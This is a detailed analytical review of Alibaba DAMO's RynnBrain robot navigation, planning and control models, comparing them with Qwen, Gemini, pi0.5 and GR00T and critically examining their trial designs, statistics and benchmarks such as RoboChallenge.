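The Qwen Team trained its model on 15.6 million samples, including 5.6 million for following directions. Many of these samples are single steps of the same route, so the number is not comparable with DAMO's count of clips. The team also reworded the directions and added a small network that predicts the robot's next eight positions. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* does not compare the model with RynnBrain-Nav. Repeating the same training from RynnBrain-8B would show whether DAMO's foundation model still helps with this much navigation data.

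General-purpose models have also become strong competitors. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports 81.3 per cent success for OpenAI's model on 100 R2R-CE routes, with one camera and no special navigation training. The result depends heavily on the software around the model, since a different set-up in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) succeeded on only 26 of 50 routes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that even simple robot tasks took far too much time and money for commercial use, so an 8B model with downloadable weights can still be the more practical choice.

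### From the simulator to a real building

The simulated agent is easier to steer than a real robot. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), it has a radius of only 10 centimetres in R2R-CE and slides along any obstacle it hits. A route that scrapes a door frame can therefore count as a success, although a real robot might get stuck there. RxR-CE is stricter, with a radius of 18 centimetres and no sliding.

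The simulator also pauses while the model computes its next action. In a real corridor, people keep walking during that time, so the latest picture may be out of date when the robot moves. Simulated pictures also look different from real ones, which the Qwen Team considers a major obstacle. It used an image-editing model to make its simulated training pictures look more like photographs.

Some newer tests, including VLN-PE and VLNVerse, simulate the robot's physical movement. On VLN-PE, Qwen-RobotNav-8B succeeded on 65.5 per cent of routes and fell on about 4 per cent. On VLNVerse, it succeeded on 63.8 per cent with detailed directions but 46.6 per cent with brief ones that left out intermediate steps. Dang and colleagues report no results for RynnBrain-Nav on either test.

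They do show two examples from a real building. In one, the directions lead past a whiteboard to a red fire hydrant. In the other, they lead past a white desk to some vending machines. Few homes have a fire hydrant or a vending machine, so the model can evidently follow directions with landmarks that are rare in its training buildings. But Dang and colleagues chose these two examples and do not say how many attempts failed, so we cannot infer a success rate from them.

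The Qwen Team's real-world evidence also consists of selected examples. In one, a four-legged robot walks 21.78 metres through an exhibition hall to a mock medical room, then returns walking backwards. But the team did measure the speed of its 4B model, which takes about 0.2 seconds per prediction on the robot's onboard computer. Dang and colleagues give no such figure for RynnBrain-Nav. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers a 30-centimetre step in 0.6 seconds, so the model would need to choose each action within that time to keep the robot from pausing.

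## RynnBrain-Plan: fruit sorting and household tasks

RynnBrain-Plan, which comes in 8B and 30B versions, turns a request such as "Tidy up the desktop" into a sequence of steps that a robot can carry out. Like RynnBrain-Nav, it makes a series of decisions that change what the camera shows next, but each decision covers a whole action, such as picking up an apple and putting it somewhere else.

### How the planner works

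At each turn, the planner receives new camera pictures and the dialogue so far, which contains the request, the earlier pictures and its own earlier answers. It then writes the next sub-task in the same format as the foundation models' planning data, with a box around the object, a grip point and a destination. A low-level policy or a person carries out the sub-task before the next turn begins.

In one of DAMO's test tasks, the planner has to sort the fruits on a table into categories and arrange each category in a row, on either side of a mug. Suppose there are two apples and two lemons. With invented coordinates, and leaving out the frame numbers, the dialogue might go like this:

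| Turn | Newest picture | Planner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fruits lie scattered around the mug | Pick up the apple (box from (610, 300) to (700, 390)) at (655, 345) and place it to the left of the mug at (250, 400). |
| 2 | One apple is to the left of the mug | Pick up the other apple (box from (520, 640) to (610, 730)) at (565, 685) and place it in line with the first at (250, 550). |
| 3 | The apples form a row | Pick up the lemon (box from (130, 700) to (210, 760)) at (170, 730) and place it to the right of the mug at (750, 400). |
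| 4 | One lemon is to the right of the mug | Pick up the other lemon (box from (420, 200) to (500, 260)) at (460, 230) and place it in line with the first at (750, 550). |

The earlier answers help because a picture can be ambiguous. At turn 2, the newest picture shows an apple to the left of the mug, but not whether the robot put it there. The answer from turn 1 makes this clear, along with which side is for apples. A planner without that record might move the same apple to the right, then back to the left.

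The foundation models had learned planning only from single question-and-answer pairs. To teach the planner to use a longer dialogue, Dang and colleagues trained it further on a few hundred multi-turn examples made in-house. They marked coordinates only in the last frame of each turn. Objects move during a job, so a location in an older frame may be out of date when the gripper arrives.

"A few hundred" probably counts whole demonstrations, since DAMO collected 100 for each of three tasks. If a typical demonstration has eight sub-tasks, 300 demonstrations would contain 2,400 planning answers. That is still far fewer than the 160,000 planning samples used to train the foundation models.

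DAMO has published the planner's prompt, but developers may need to edit it before reusing it. After the placeholder for the goal, it still contains instructions about pens and rubbish from one of the test tasks. It also describes the model as a robot with two arms, which would be wrong for many robots. Dang and colleagues don't describe how the planner signals that a job is finished, so developers may also need their own rule for ending the dialogue.

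### Trials with a person as the robot's hand

When a robot fails to clear a table, the plan may have been wrong or the gripper may have slipped. To test only the plan, DAMO had a person carry it out with a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a handheld gripper normally used to record demonstrations for robots. Dang and colleagues treat this person as a fully reliable substitute for the policy. The trials therefore measure how well RynnBrain-Plan chooses and orders the steps, not how well a robot performs them.

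There were four tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | Arrange each type in a row | Put the rows on either side of the mug | The same, without moving the fruit in the bowl |
| Tidying a desk | Thin pens in the holder, thick pens in the order red, black, no rubbish | Thick pens in the order red, black, blue, and no used paper cups either | Same wording as medium |
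| Laying tableware | For three people | For three people, with the cups on each person's right | For four people, with the cups on each person's right |
| Clearing a table | Two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder | A second plate and two cups as well | A piece of rubbish and a bin as well |

The instruction for the last task is always "Bus the table", and the planner has to work out where each item belongs. DAMO collected demonstrations for the first three tasks but not for this one, so it tests the planner on an unfamiliar job.

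The score is task progress, the share of sub-tasks completed by the end of a trial. DAMO took the measure from Hi Robot, a 2025 system that also separates planning from motor control. If clearing a table takes eight moves and the planner gets six of them right, the score is 75 per cent, even though the table is not clear. Trained annotators did the scoring, and each published figure is an average of five runs:

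| Task | RynnBrain-Plan-8B (easy / medium / hard) | RynnBrain-Plan-30B (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | 100 / 100 / 75 | 85 / 91 / 62 |
| Tidying a desk | 100 / 41 / 55 | 84 / 92 / 75 |
| Laying tableware | 92 / 61 / 78 | 95 / 62 / 75 |
| Clearing a table | 100 / 71 / 30 | 100 / 90 / 100 |

These are good results for so little extra training. Both planners completed more than half of the sub-tasks in nearly every setting, including tasks with several conditions to remember.

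The person with the gripper may have made the plans look better than they were. If the planner marks a point two centimetres to the side of an apple, a person can still pick up the apple, but a robot that goes exactly to that point may miss it. Dang and colleagues don't say how closely the person had to follow the coordinates. The person also seldom fails at a step, so the trials hardly test whether the planner detects a dropped apple and plans another attempt.

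It is also unclear how the annotators scored forbidden actions. In the hard fruit task, the planner must not move the fruit in the bowl. If the sub-tasks cover only the fruits that should move, a planner could empty the bowl and still get full marks. Dang and colleagues publish no list of sub-tasks. They also don't say whether the annotators knew which model they were scoring, or how often two annotators agreed.

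### Is the larger planner better?

Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain-Plan-30B outperforms other models in every setting except medium tableware. This can be true only if they mean outside models, because their own 8B planner beats the 30B one in five of the twelve settings. Those five include all three levels of fruit sorting, where the 8B planner scores 100, 100 and 75 and the 30B planner scores 85, 91 and 62.

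On the nine settings with demonstrations, the two planners are nearly equal, averaging 78 for the 8B and 80 for the 30B. Many of the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. Each setting has only five runs, so one complete failure in place of a success lowers its average by 20 points, which is more than the 8B planner's 13-point lead on hard fruit sorting.

The difference on hard table clearing is much larger, with the 30B planner averaging 100 and the 8B planner 30. The 30B planner therefore completed all five runs. The 8B planner completed at most one, because two complete runs would have raised its average to at least 40. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

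Dang and colleagues conclude that the 30B planner has an "emergent" ability to handle complex unfamiliar tasks, but one task is limited evidence for this. The task is also not entirely unfamiliar, since pens, a pen holder and rubbish also appear in the desk task, and cups in the tableware task. The planner had to combine things it had practised separately, under a vaguer instruction. Tasks with none of the same objects, such as packing a suitcase or sorting laundry, would better show how far the ability extends.

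The difficulty levels are also unreliable. Both planners score higher on the hard tableware task than on the medium one, although the only change is the addition of a fourth person. This may be because of how task progress is calculated. If each person gets a cup and a plate, one mistake takes away a sixth of the score with three people but an eighth with four. The medium and hard desk tasks have identical instructions, so they must differ in what was on the desk, unless DAMO copied the wrong text into its report. The 8B planner again scores higher on the hard version.

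On this evidence, the 30B planner is the safer choice for jobs that change from day to day. A developer who can record demonstrations of the exact job has no clear reason to prefer it to the smaller planner.

### Gemini and Qwen without practice

DAMO compared its planners with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Qwen3-VL-30B, the base model of its larger planner. Most of these scores appear only in a chart, but Dang and colleagues give approximate figures for two of the hard tasks:

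| Hard task | RynnBrain-Plan-8B | RynnBrain-Plan-30B | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a desk | 55 | 75 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Clearing a table | 30 | 100 | about 60 | under 10 |

Gemini was more competitive on some other tasks. On medium tableware, RynnBrain-Plan-30B scored 62, and the model that beat it seems to be Gemini.

Huanqiu's launch report presents this as proof that RynnBrain is adaptable, saying that a few hundred training examples are enough to surpass Gemini 3 Pro at planning. The trials mostly support that claim for the 30B planner, but the 8B planner got only half as far as Gemini on the one hard task that none of the models had practised.

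The comparison is also uneven. RynnBrain-Plan had trained on 100 demonstrations of each of the first three tasks. Dang and colleagues mention no examples for Gemini or Qwen, in training or in the prompt, so both apparently had only the instruction and the pictures.

Besides planning, a model can learn the annotators' conventions from 100 demonstrations of desk tidying, such as which pens count as thick, where rubbish goes, how far apart to place the pens and how much to include in one step. A model without demonstrations has to guess these, and the annotators may mark a reasonable guess as wrong. This may partly explain why Gemini made almost no progress on desk tidying but completed more than half of the hard table clearing. A mismatch in coordinate format is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both tasks.

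The comparison shows that a small model trained for a particular job can beat a large one that wasn't. It does not show that RynnBrain's own training was necessary. To show that, DAMO would have had to train Qwen3-VL-30B on the same 300 demonstrations and test it on the same tables. DAMO did make this kind of comparison for navigation and robot control, so its absence here is a noticeable gap. An even easier test would have been to add a few demonstrations to Gemini's prompt.

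### Planning without the dialogue

DAMO also trained versions of both planners on single-turn examples, in which the model answers one question at a time with no earlier turns. The effect was drastic:

| Task | 8B, single-turn (easy / medium / hard) | 30B, single-turn (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting fruit | 72 / 20 / 0 | 75 / 30 / 0 |
| Tidying a desk | 60 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 10 / 0 |
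| Laying tableware | 34 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 / 0 |
| Clearing a table | 90 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 0 / 0 |

Both planners' scores fall to zero on every hard task. Across all twelve settings, the average score drops from 75 to 23 for the 8B planner and from 84 to 25 for the 30B planner.

The single-turn planners make some progress on medium fruit sorting and complete at least 90 per cent of the easy table clearing. The clearing task involves only a few objects, and one look at the scene shows most of what remains to be done. These results are a little better than Dang and colleagues' description, which says that the single-turn planners can do only the easy tasks, and do even those very badly.

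This experiment is the most direct evidence that RynnBrain-Plan uses memory, mainly in the form of a written record of its earlier answers. In the single-turn format that DAMO used for the foundation models, the model still received the frames from before the current step, but not its own earlier answers. If DAMO used the same format here, the planners could still see the earlier frames, and most of the benefit came from the record of their previous instructions to the robot. That would fit the benchmark results, in which the foundation models were no better than Qwen3-VL at recalling events from a long video.

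However, a lack of memory alone doesn't easily explain the zeros. On the first step of a job, when there is nothing to remember, a single-turn planner has the same information as a multi-turn one. It should sometimes get that step right and earn partial credit for task progress, but neither planner completed a sub-task in five runs of any hard task.

The annotators may have used large sub-tasks, such as "all the apples are in a row". A planner that places one apple correctly and then keeps moving it around would complete none of these. Or training on isolated steps may have made the planner worse at starting a complicated job. Gemini 3 Pro got about 60 per cent of the way through the hard table clearing without any of DAMO's training, so a model evidently doesn't need DAMO's multi-turn examples to make progress on that task.

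The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of training and input, because the single-turn planners differ from the multi-turn planner in how they were trained and, presumably, in what they received during the trial. DAMO could separate these effects by giving the trained multi-turn planner a task first without its earlier answers and then without its earlier images. These tests would show how much the planner relies on each.

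### A task resumed after an interruption

At launch, Alibaba gave the example of a robot returning to an interrupted job. The Huanqiu report and TMTPost's *Alibaba Unveils Embodied Intelligence Foundation Model RynnBrain, Open-Sources Seven Other Models* (2026) describe it in almost the same words, and Zhang repeated it a day later. All three accounts call the jobs "Task A" and "Task B", without identifying the robot, the length of the interruption or any result. They probably all took the example from the same announcement. Dang and colleagues' technical report contains no trial of this kind.

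The example describes what the model should be able to do, and the planner's design makes it plausible. If somebody interrupts the fruit sorting after the third step and asks the robot to lay the table, the planner can later use its three earlier answers to continue with the second lemon, provided the software keeps the dialogue.

A written record also takes fewer tokens than pictures. One sentence with its coordinates might take about 100 tokens, whereas a 640 by 480 pixel picture takes 300. A robot could therefore delete its old pictures and keep the text of a hundred steps in roughly 10,000 tokens. This would let it return to a job after a much longer break than it could with pictures alone.

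But the record contains the planner's instructions rather than their outcomes. If the gripper dropped the lemon at step 3, or someone took an apple during the interruption, the record would be wrong and the planner would have to rely on the newest picture. DAMO doesn't describe any training examples with interruptions or with objects that move during them.

The claim would be simple to test with the same tables and handheld gripper. The testers would interrupt half the runs for a few minutes or an hour, move an object in some of them, and compare task progress with the uninterrupted runs.

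### Runs without a person

In its last set of trials, DAMO connected RynnBrain-Plan to RynnBrain-VLA, its robot control policy, on a Franka robot arm. The planner writes each sub-task with its coordinates, and the policy receives that text and the picture in which the planner marked the locations. The robot, not a person, carries out the steps.

Dang and colleagues report "robust performance" on jobs with many steps and give an example. They don't give a success rate, the number of attempts or a list of the jobs they tried, so the reader can't tell whether the example is typical or the best of many.

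High planning scores do not guarantee a good result, because small failures add up. Suppose a table has nine objects to clear, the plan is perfect, and the policy moves each object correctly 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all nine moves succeed at the first attempt is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The system would need to notice its failures and try again, and the trials with a person hardly tested this ability.

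For comparison, DAMO had Gemini write plans in words alone and π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, carry them out. According to Dang and colleagues, this combination often picked up or put down the wrong thing when there were several identical objects or when the exact position mattered. They see this as clear proof that plans with coordinates are valuable.

The reasoning for including coordinates in the plan is sound. If there are three identical cups on the table, a box shows the policy which one the planner meant, while "pick up the cup on the left" leaves the policy to work it out. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because DAMO doesn't report the number of mistakes and changed the planner, the policy and the form of the plan at once. The mistakes could have come from π0.5, which might have confused the cups even with a better plan. Running RynnBrain-Plan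 and RynnBrain-VLA on the same tables with and without the coordinates would show what the coordinates contribute.

### What the published examples show

DAMO's examples of the planner look alike at first glance, but they come from quite different set-ups:

| Example in the technical report | What carried out the plan |
|---|---|
| One step of a task from AgiBot's robot recordings | Nothing, since the model only wrote the next step |
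| Two tasks with several steps | A person with the handheld gripper |
| One task with several steps | RynnBrain-VLA |

The distinction matters most for fruit sorting, one of the planner's best tasks, because a person moved the fruit in the trials with published scores. Those scores don't measure how often a robot could do the job by itself.

On their project page, Dang and colleagues also show videos under the heading "Real-Robot Demos". They do not state in the page's text which robot or model was used in each clip, how many attempts there were, whether anyone edited the footage or whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. Such videos can show only that something worked at least once. The missing details do not mean that the videos are misleading, and robot developers often publish clips with as little explanation.

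In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud goes further and says that RynnBrain can carry out complex tasks in the real world. The combined runs on the Franka arm are the closest thing to evidence for this in the February report, but it gives no figures for them.

The July report on RynnBrain 1.1 includes no new trials of a planner, with a person or with a robot. Li and colleagues kept the format of the planning data, but their robot trials test only the new version of RynnBrain-VLA. Developers who want to know how the newer models plan household tasks will have to run their own tests. The February tasks are a convenient starting point because DAMO published the instructions for all of them.

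## RynnBrain-VLA: trials of robot control

In most of the planning trials, a person with a handheld gripper carried out the steps that RynnBrain-Plan wrote. RynnBrain-VLA is DAMO's policy for having a robot perform those steps. DAMO has described two versions under the same name. The February version controls a single Franka arm, and the July version, based on RynnBrain 1.1, controls three very different robots.

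### From text to movement

A robot arm needs a precise number for each joint many times a second, and a language model that wrote these numbers as text would be too slow. Dang and colleagues instead use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a short run of motor commands called an action chunk. In the July version, a chunk covers 32 moments, so a robot with 23 controllable parts gets 736 numbers at once.

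Training uses recordings of a person steering the robot. In the standard form of flow matching, the software takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε of the same size. It picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x = t × A + (1 − t) × ε

The model receives x, t, the camera pictures and the instruction, and predicts A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true direction. Unlike the loss for coordinates written as text, this loss measures distance, so a small error increases it less than a large one does.

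To move the robot, the software starts with random noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the model predicts. Suppose one joint should move by 0.6 and its random starting value is −0.2. The correct direction is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. With four equal steps, each adds 0.2, so the value goes from −0.2 to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and finally 0.6.

Starting from noise helps when several movements would work. If the robot passes a cup on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, a model trained to predict the average movement would steer it into the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points produce a movement to the left and others a movement to the right.

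In the February version, RynnBrain-2B does the denoising. DAMO added only three small layers, which convert the noisy actions and t into the model's internal format and its output back into actions. The images, instruction and actions all pass through the same network. The actions come last in the input, so the model can process the images and instruction once and reuse that work at every denoising step.

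### How the planner's coordinates reach the policy

The February prompt begins with a picture taken at the start of the sub-task, followed by an instruction in the planner's format that includes the object's box and grip point. It then gives the current pictures from three cameras and the robot's state, and ends with a question about what action the robot should take.

The starting picture stays in the prompt because the coordinates refer to it. The arm may hide the object from one camera as it moves, so the policy has to match the marked object with what the other cameras show. DAMO reports no test in which somebody moved the object after the starting picture was taken.

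Dang and colleagues trained the policy on recordings of six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. They don't say how many recordings they used. Training ran for 60,000 steps with 32 samples each, or 1.92 million samples in total, so it probably used each recording many times.

The sample prompt for the July version is only an instruction to pour wine into a glass and put the glass on the table. It includes no starting picture or coordinates. If the trials used prompts like this, they tested the policy without the planner's most distinctive contribution. The prompt also lacks RynnBrain 1.1's contact points and 3D boxes, so these could help only through what the model learned from them in training.

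### The February trials

In the first two tests, the robot had to pick up bread or a bowl from among four objects, mostly of one kind. The third test had six objects, evenly divided between two kinds. Each policy made ten attempts per test, with a new arrangement and target each time.

DAMO compared RynnBrain-VLA with two other policies. One started from Qwen3-VL and had the same design and data format. The other was π0.5, which DAMO trained further and gave the same starting picture and style of instruction. Converted to counts out of 30, the results are:

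| Policy | Touched the right object first | Picked up any object | Picked up the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 29 | 24 | 23 (77%) |
| Qwen3-VL with the same recipe | 30 | 18 | 18 (60%) |
| π0.5 | 17 | 20 | 14 (47%) |

The Qwen-based policy went to the right object every time, which was one more time than RynnBrain-VLA did. Dang and colleagues credit RynnBrain-VLA with better localisation as well as better grasping, but these figures show an advantage only in grasping. RynnBrain-VLA may still be better at choosing exactly where to grip, which the trials didn't measure separately.

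The instruction marked the target, so the policies did not have to identify it from a description. Qwen3-VL could already use the coordinate scale, which probably explains its perfect score.

π0.5 had the opposite problem. It often went to the wrong object, but when it touched the right one first, it usually picked it up. Dividing its successes by its correct first touches gives 14 of 17, or 82 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for RynnBrain-VLA and 60 per cent for the Qwen-based policy. Dang and colleagues blame π0.5's weak matching of images with text. Unfamiliarity with DAMO's coordinates could be another reason.

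RynnBrain-VLA's lead over the Qwen-based policy is five successes in 30 attempts. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is:

√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 30 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.12

The lead is 17 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −6 to +40. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in four. The lead over π0.5 is 30 points, with an interval from 7 to 53, so chance is a less likely explanation.

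The trials covered only picking objects up, although the training tasks also included putting them down. The trials probably also used the training objects, since there were only three.

### One set of numbers for three robots

The July version controls the Astribot S1, which has two arms with grippers and a movable torso and head, the Tianji-Wuji, which has two arms with many-jointed hands, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands. To train one policy on all of them, Li and colleagues gave every robot the same list of 81 numbers, of which each uses only some:

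| Part of the body | Numbers in the list | Astribot S1 | Tianji-Wuji | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Position and direction of the arm's end | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fingers | 40 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| Torso | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **81** | **23** | **54** | **14** |

During training, a mask selects which values count toward the loss for each robot. Astribot recordings contain no finger data, so the mask excludes the model's predictions for the 40 finger values. The model learns to predict arm joint values from both Astribot and Tianji-Wuji recordings.

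For the G1 humanoid, the policy outputs 14 numbers for the fingers and another 64, outside the shared list, that describe whole-body movement in compressed form. A separate controller called SONIC converts all 78 into joint positions. The G1 therefore shares only finger numbers with the Tianji-Wuji and no numbers with the Astribot, although all three robots share the network that processes pictures and instructions.

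Even with the shared list, turning the third joint by 20 degrees can move one arm forward and another sideways. Alibaba's Qwen Team tested the effect of this with its own VLA, described in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The team trained the model on one two-armed robot, then ran it in simulation on others it had never controlled. On a UR5 arm, the model succeeded in 4.1 per cent of attempts when it used joint angles and 22.8 per cent when it described movements relative to the camera picture.

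None of DAMO's three robots uses the part of the list for the arm's end. Li and colleagues say that adding a robot requires only a new layer to translate commands and sensor readings, with no change to the model or the control software. But DAMO reports no trial on a robot whose recordings were not used in training, so developers will probably still need to record demonstrations on the new robot.

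### Planning the next movement during the current one

If a robot finishes one chunk before the model starts on the next, it has to pause. If it switches abruptly to a new chunk, it may jerk, because the new chunk can follow a different route. For example, the old chunk might pass a bottle on the left and the new one on the right.

The July version uses real-time chunking, a method from Physical Intelligence researchers. After every five steps of the 32-step chunk, the model starts predicting a new chunk while the robot carries on with the old one. The old chunk guides the new one during denoising. Its influence is strongest on the steps the robot will have taken before the new chunk is ready, then falls gradually to zero. The new chunk therefore begins where the robot will be, but its later steps can respond to the latest pictures.

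The software estimates the delay from the model's last ten predictions. If a prediction takes as long as three steps, the first five steps and these three have full influence on the new chunk, so it must match the old one for eight steps before it can start to differ.

One control loop runs 30 times a second and controls when the model predicts. A faster loop fills in the movement between the model's steps and sends commands to the robot 200 times a second. Li and colleagues do not state whether the model's steps also run at 30 a second. If they do, a chunk lasts just over a second and the model starts a new one every sixth of a second. In the trials, the model ran on a workstation connected to the robot, using one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card.

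### The July trials

Li and colleagues compared the policies on three tasks, with 20 trials each and objects in random starting positions. In the first, the Astribot had to sprinkle petals from a container and check that the container was empty before going on. In the second, it had to pour wine into a glass. In the third, the Tianji-Wuji had to grasp spatulas with its fingers. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every sub-task.

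| Policy | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Average | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on all tasks together | 85% | 95% | 95% | 91.67% | 55 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on each task separately | 85% | 80% | 95% | 86.67% | 52 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.33% | 44 |
| π0.5 | 60% | 65% | 70% | 65% | 39 |
| Qwen-based policy | 65% | 65% | 50% | 60% | 36 |

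GR00T N1.7 is NVIDIA's VLA. Using the same calculation as for February, the differences are:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA against the Qwen-based policy | +27 | +12 to +42 |
| RynnBrain-VLA against π0.5 | +22 | +7 to +36 |
| RynnBrain-VLA against GR00T N1.7 | +13 | −1 to +27 |
| Joint against separate training | +5 | −6 to +16 |

The comparison with the Qwen-based policy is the most informative because the two policies differed only in the weights they started from. Both learned from the same recordings, with the same settings, number of training steps and chunk length. If they were equally good, a gap of 16 successes would occur by chance about once in 500 experiments. This is much stronger evidence that RynnBrain's extra training helps with robot control than the February trials provided.

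GR00T and π0.5 differ from RynnBrain-VLA in design, earlier training and chunk length. Li and colleagues chose a chunk length for each model to get its best performance, which is fair to the other two models but makes it harder to say why one policy did better.

Even for the Qwen comparison, Li and colleagues don't give the size of the base models or the number of recordings. They also don't describe any repeated training runs. Training either policy again could produce a somewhat better or worse one, and the confidence intervals don't include this variation.

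All three additional successes came from the wine task, and a difference of three in 60 could easily be due to chance, so the result is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' suggestion that robots can learn from each other through joint training. It does show that one policy could learn several tasks and control several robots without an obvious loss in performance, which is useful because a developer has only one policy to maintain.

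The humanoid also had to pull a chair. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90 per cent) and GR00T, with the same SONIC controller, in 15 of 20 (75 per cent). That is too few trials to show which policy is better.

### Where the attempts failed

Li and colleagues don't describe how the failed attempts went wrong, but their process score, the share of sub-tasks completed, gives some indication of how far they got. The spatula task has three sub-tasks, so 20 trials have 60. The Qwen-based policy completed 33 of them, or 55 per cent. Its ten successful trials account for 30, which leaves three for the ten failures. The policy must therefore have completed no sub-tasks in at least seven of the failed trials.

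The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Policy | Failed trials | Sub-tasks completed in failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based policy | 24 | 21 of 93 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 16 of 85 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 | 25 of 67 |
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained separately | 8 | 12 of 35 |

The sub-tasks are done in order, so the Qwen-based policy usually failed early. That would fit the February trials, in which it found the right object but often failed to pick it up. Li and colleagues instead emphasise that RynnBrain-VLA fails less often at intermediate stages. To find the cause of the early failures, a developer would need to know whether the hand missed the spatula, closed too soon or let it slip.

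### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar places

In both sets of trials, DAMO tested the policies on the same kinds of task it had trained them on. It varied the positions of the objects, and Li and colleagues describe the July settings as diverse and lifelike, but they don't say that any room or object was new to the policy. A robot that learned to pour wine in one room may fail to do it in an unfamiliar one.

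This matters for the comparison with π0.5 and GR00T, which were trained extensively on robot movements before they were trained on DAMO's recordings. RynnBrain had no such earlier training, which Dang and colleagues present as an advantage because it saves a great deal of data. But the benefit of that training may appear only in unfamiliar conditions.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* tests this directly in simulation. The Qwen Team trained one version of its model with large-scale robot data and one without, then gave both the same recordings from a tidy scene. Under similar conditions, the first version succeeded in 73.2 per cent of attempts and the second in 71.6. When the team changed the background, lighting, table height and clutter all at once, the first fell to 62.6 per cent and the second to 22.6.

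In an unfamiliar room, RynnBrain-VLA might keep more of its performance than the second version, because its base model had learned about objects and places in many homes. But it could also lose its lead over π0.5. DAMO could test this by repeating the wine task with different bottles and glasses in several homes that do not appear in the recordings.

### Tests on other people's robots

The people who place the objects can also affect the result. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that developers testing their own models tended, after a few attempts, to move objects to positions where the robot did well. Testers who knew little about the task produced unstable results because they sometimes chose a favourable position by accident. The measured success rate could change from 0 to 100 per cent with the same model, task and objects.

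DAMO says that it randomised the positions, but not how it did so or whether the testers knew which policy was running. There is no sign that the testers favoured DAMO's own policy. As a safeguard in comparisons, Yakefu and colleagues suggest setting out the objects first and then letting software choose the policy without telling the tester.

Researchers at the robotics company Dexmal and at Hugging Face created RoboChallenge, which lets developers test policies on its robots over the internet. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks at or around a table, such as folding a dishcloth, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. Entrants receive up to 1,000 demonstrations per task. Before each attempt, a tester lines up the objects with a reference picture laid over the live camera image, so every policy starts from nearly the same scene.

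In June 2026, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip, entered as "Lira" and "Atlas", took the top two places, according to 李, in *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列，三大模型让机器人学会“边走、边看、边思考”*, an article on Wallstreetcn. The Qwen Team's report gives these results for policies that each had to learn all the tasks for one type of robot:

| Policy | Success rate on Table30 | Score for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
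| Qwen-RobotManip | 45% | 59.83 |
| DM0 | 37% | 48.43 |
| π0.5 | 17.67% | 31.27 |
| GR00T | 15.33% | 32.29 |
| π0 | 9% | 20.22 |

Even the winner performed very unevenly. It succeeded in every attempt at four tasks, including stacking bowls and turning on a tap, but failed every attempt at eight others. One of those eight was opening a drawer, which DM0 did nine times out of ten.

RynnBrain-VLA's success rates of 87 and 92 per cent can't be compared with the Table30 scores, because Table30 was evidently a much harder test. π0.5 and GR00T scored 65 and 73 per cent in DAMO's trials, where each model learned one task at a time. When Yakefu and colleagues trained π0.5 separately for each Table30 task, it scored 42.67 per cent.

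DAMO's reports give no RoboChallenge result for RynnBrain-VLA, and the Qwen Team's table does not list it. It is uncertain whether the model has ever taken part, since it could have entered later or under another name, as Qwen-RobotManip did. DAMO could enter it without publishing the weights, because entrants run their models on their own computers. RoboChallenge offers four types of robot, including the Franka arm, which the February version of RynnBrain-VLA controls.

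The same arrangement is also RoboChallenge's main weakness. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check which model an entrant runs, or whether a person is helping it. But they publish videos of the attempts, which outsiders have used to score the runs again. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) does this for Table30 with a separate AI model, using ten attempts per task.

In *RoboArena*, testers at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. Its first ranking drew on more than 600 comparisons. This method covers more varied conditions than a fixed list of tasks, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as testers and then left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. The ranking now marks models with few tests.

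*RoboDojo* (2026) has eight tasks that give a policy new instructions requiring familiar skills in a different context. They would be a useful test of DAMO's view that a better understanding of scenes leads to better control.

According to 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026), a Chinese technology report from November, the best success rate on Table30 rose from just over 40 per cent to almost 70 within a year, and the leader changed several times.

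The same report describes a contest in which outside developers had 48 hours to adapt another open model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, to a two-armed robot. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but none covered the star fruit and green pepper used in the test, so the teams had to record their own. One team added more than a hundred recordings that didn't match the test well, and never beat its first-round score. Outside developers can't adapt and test RynnBrain-VLA in this way unless DAMO releases its weights.

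## RynnBrain in Alibaba's robotics programme

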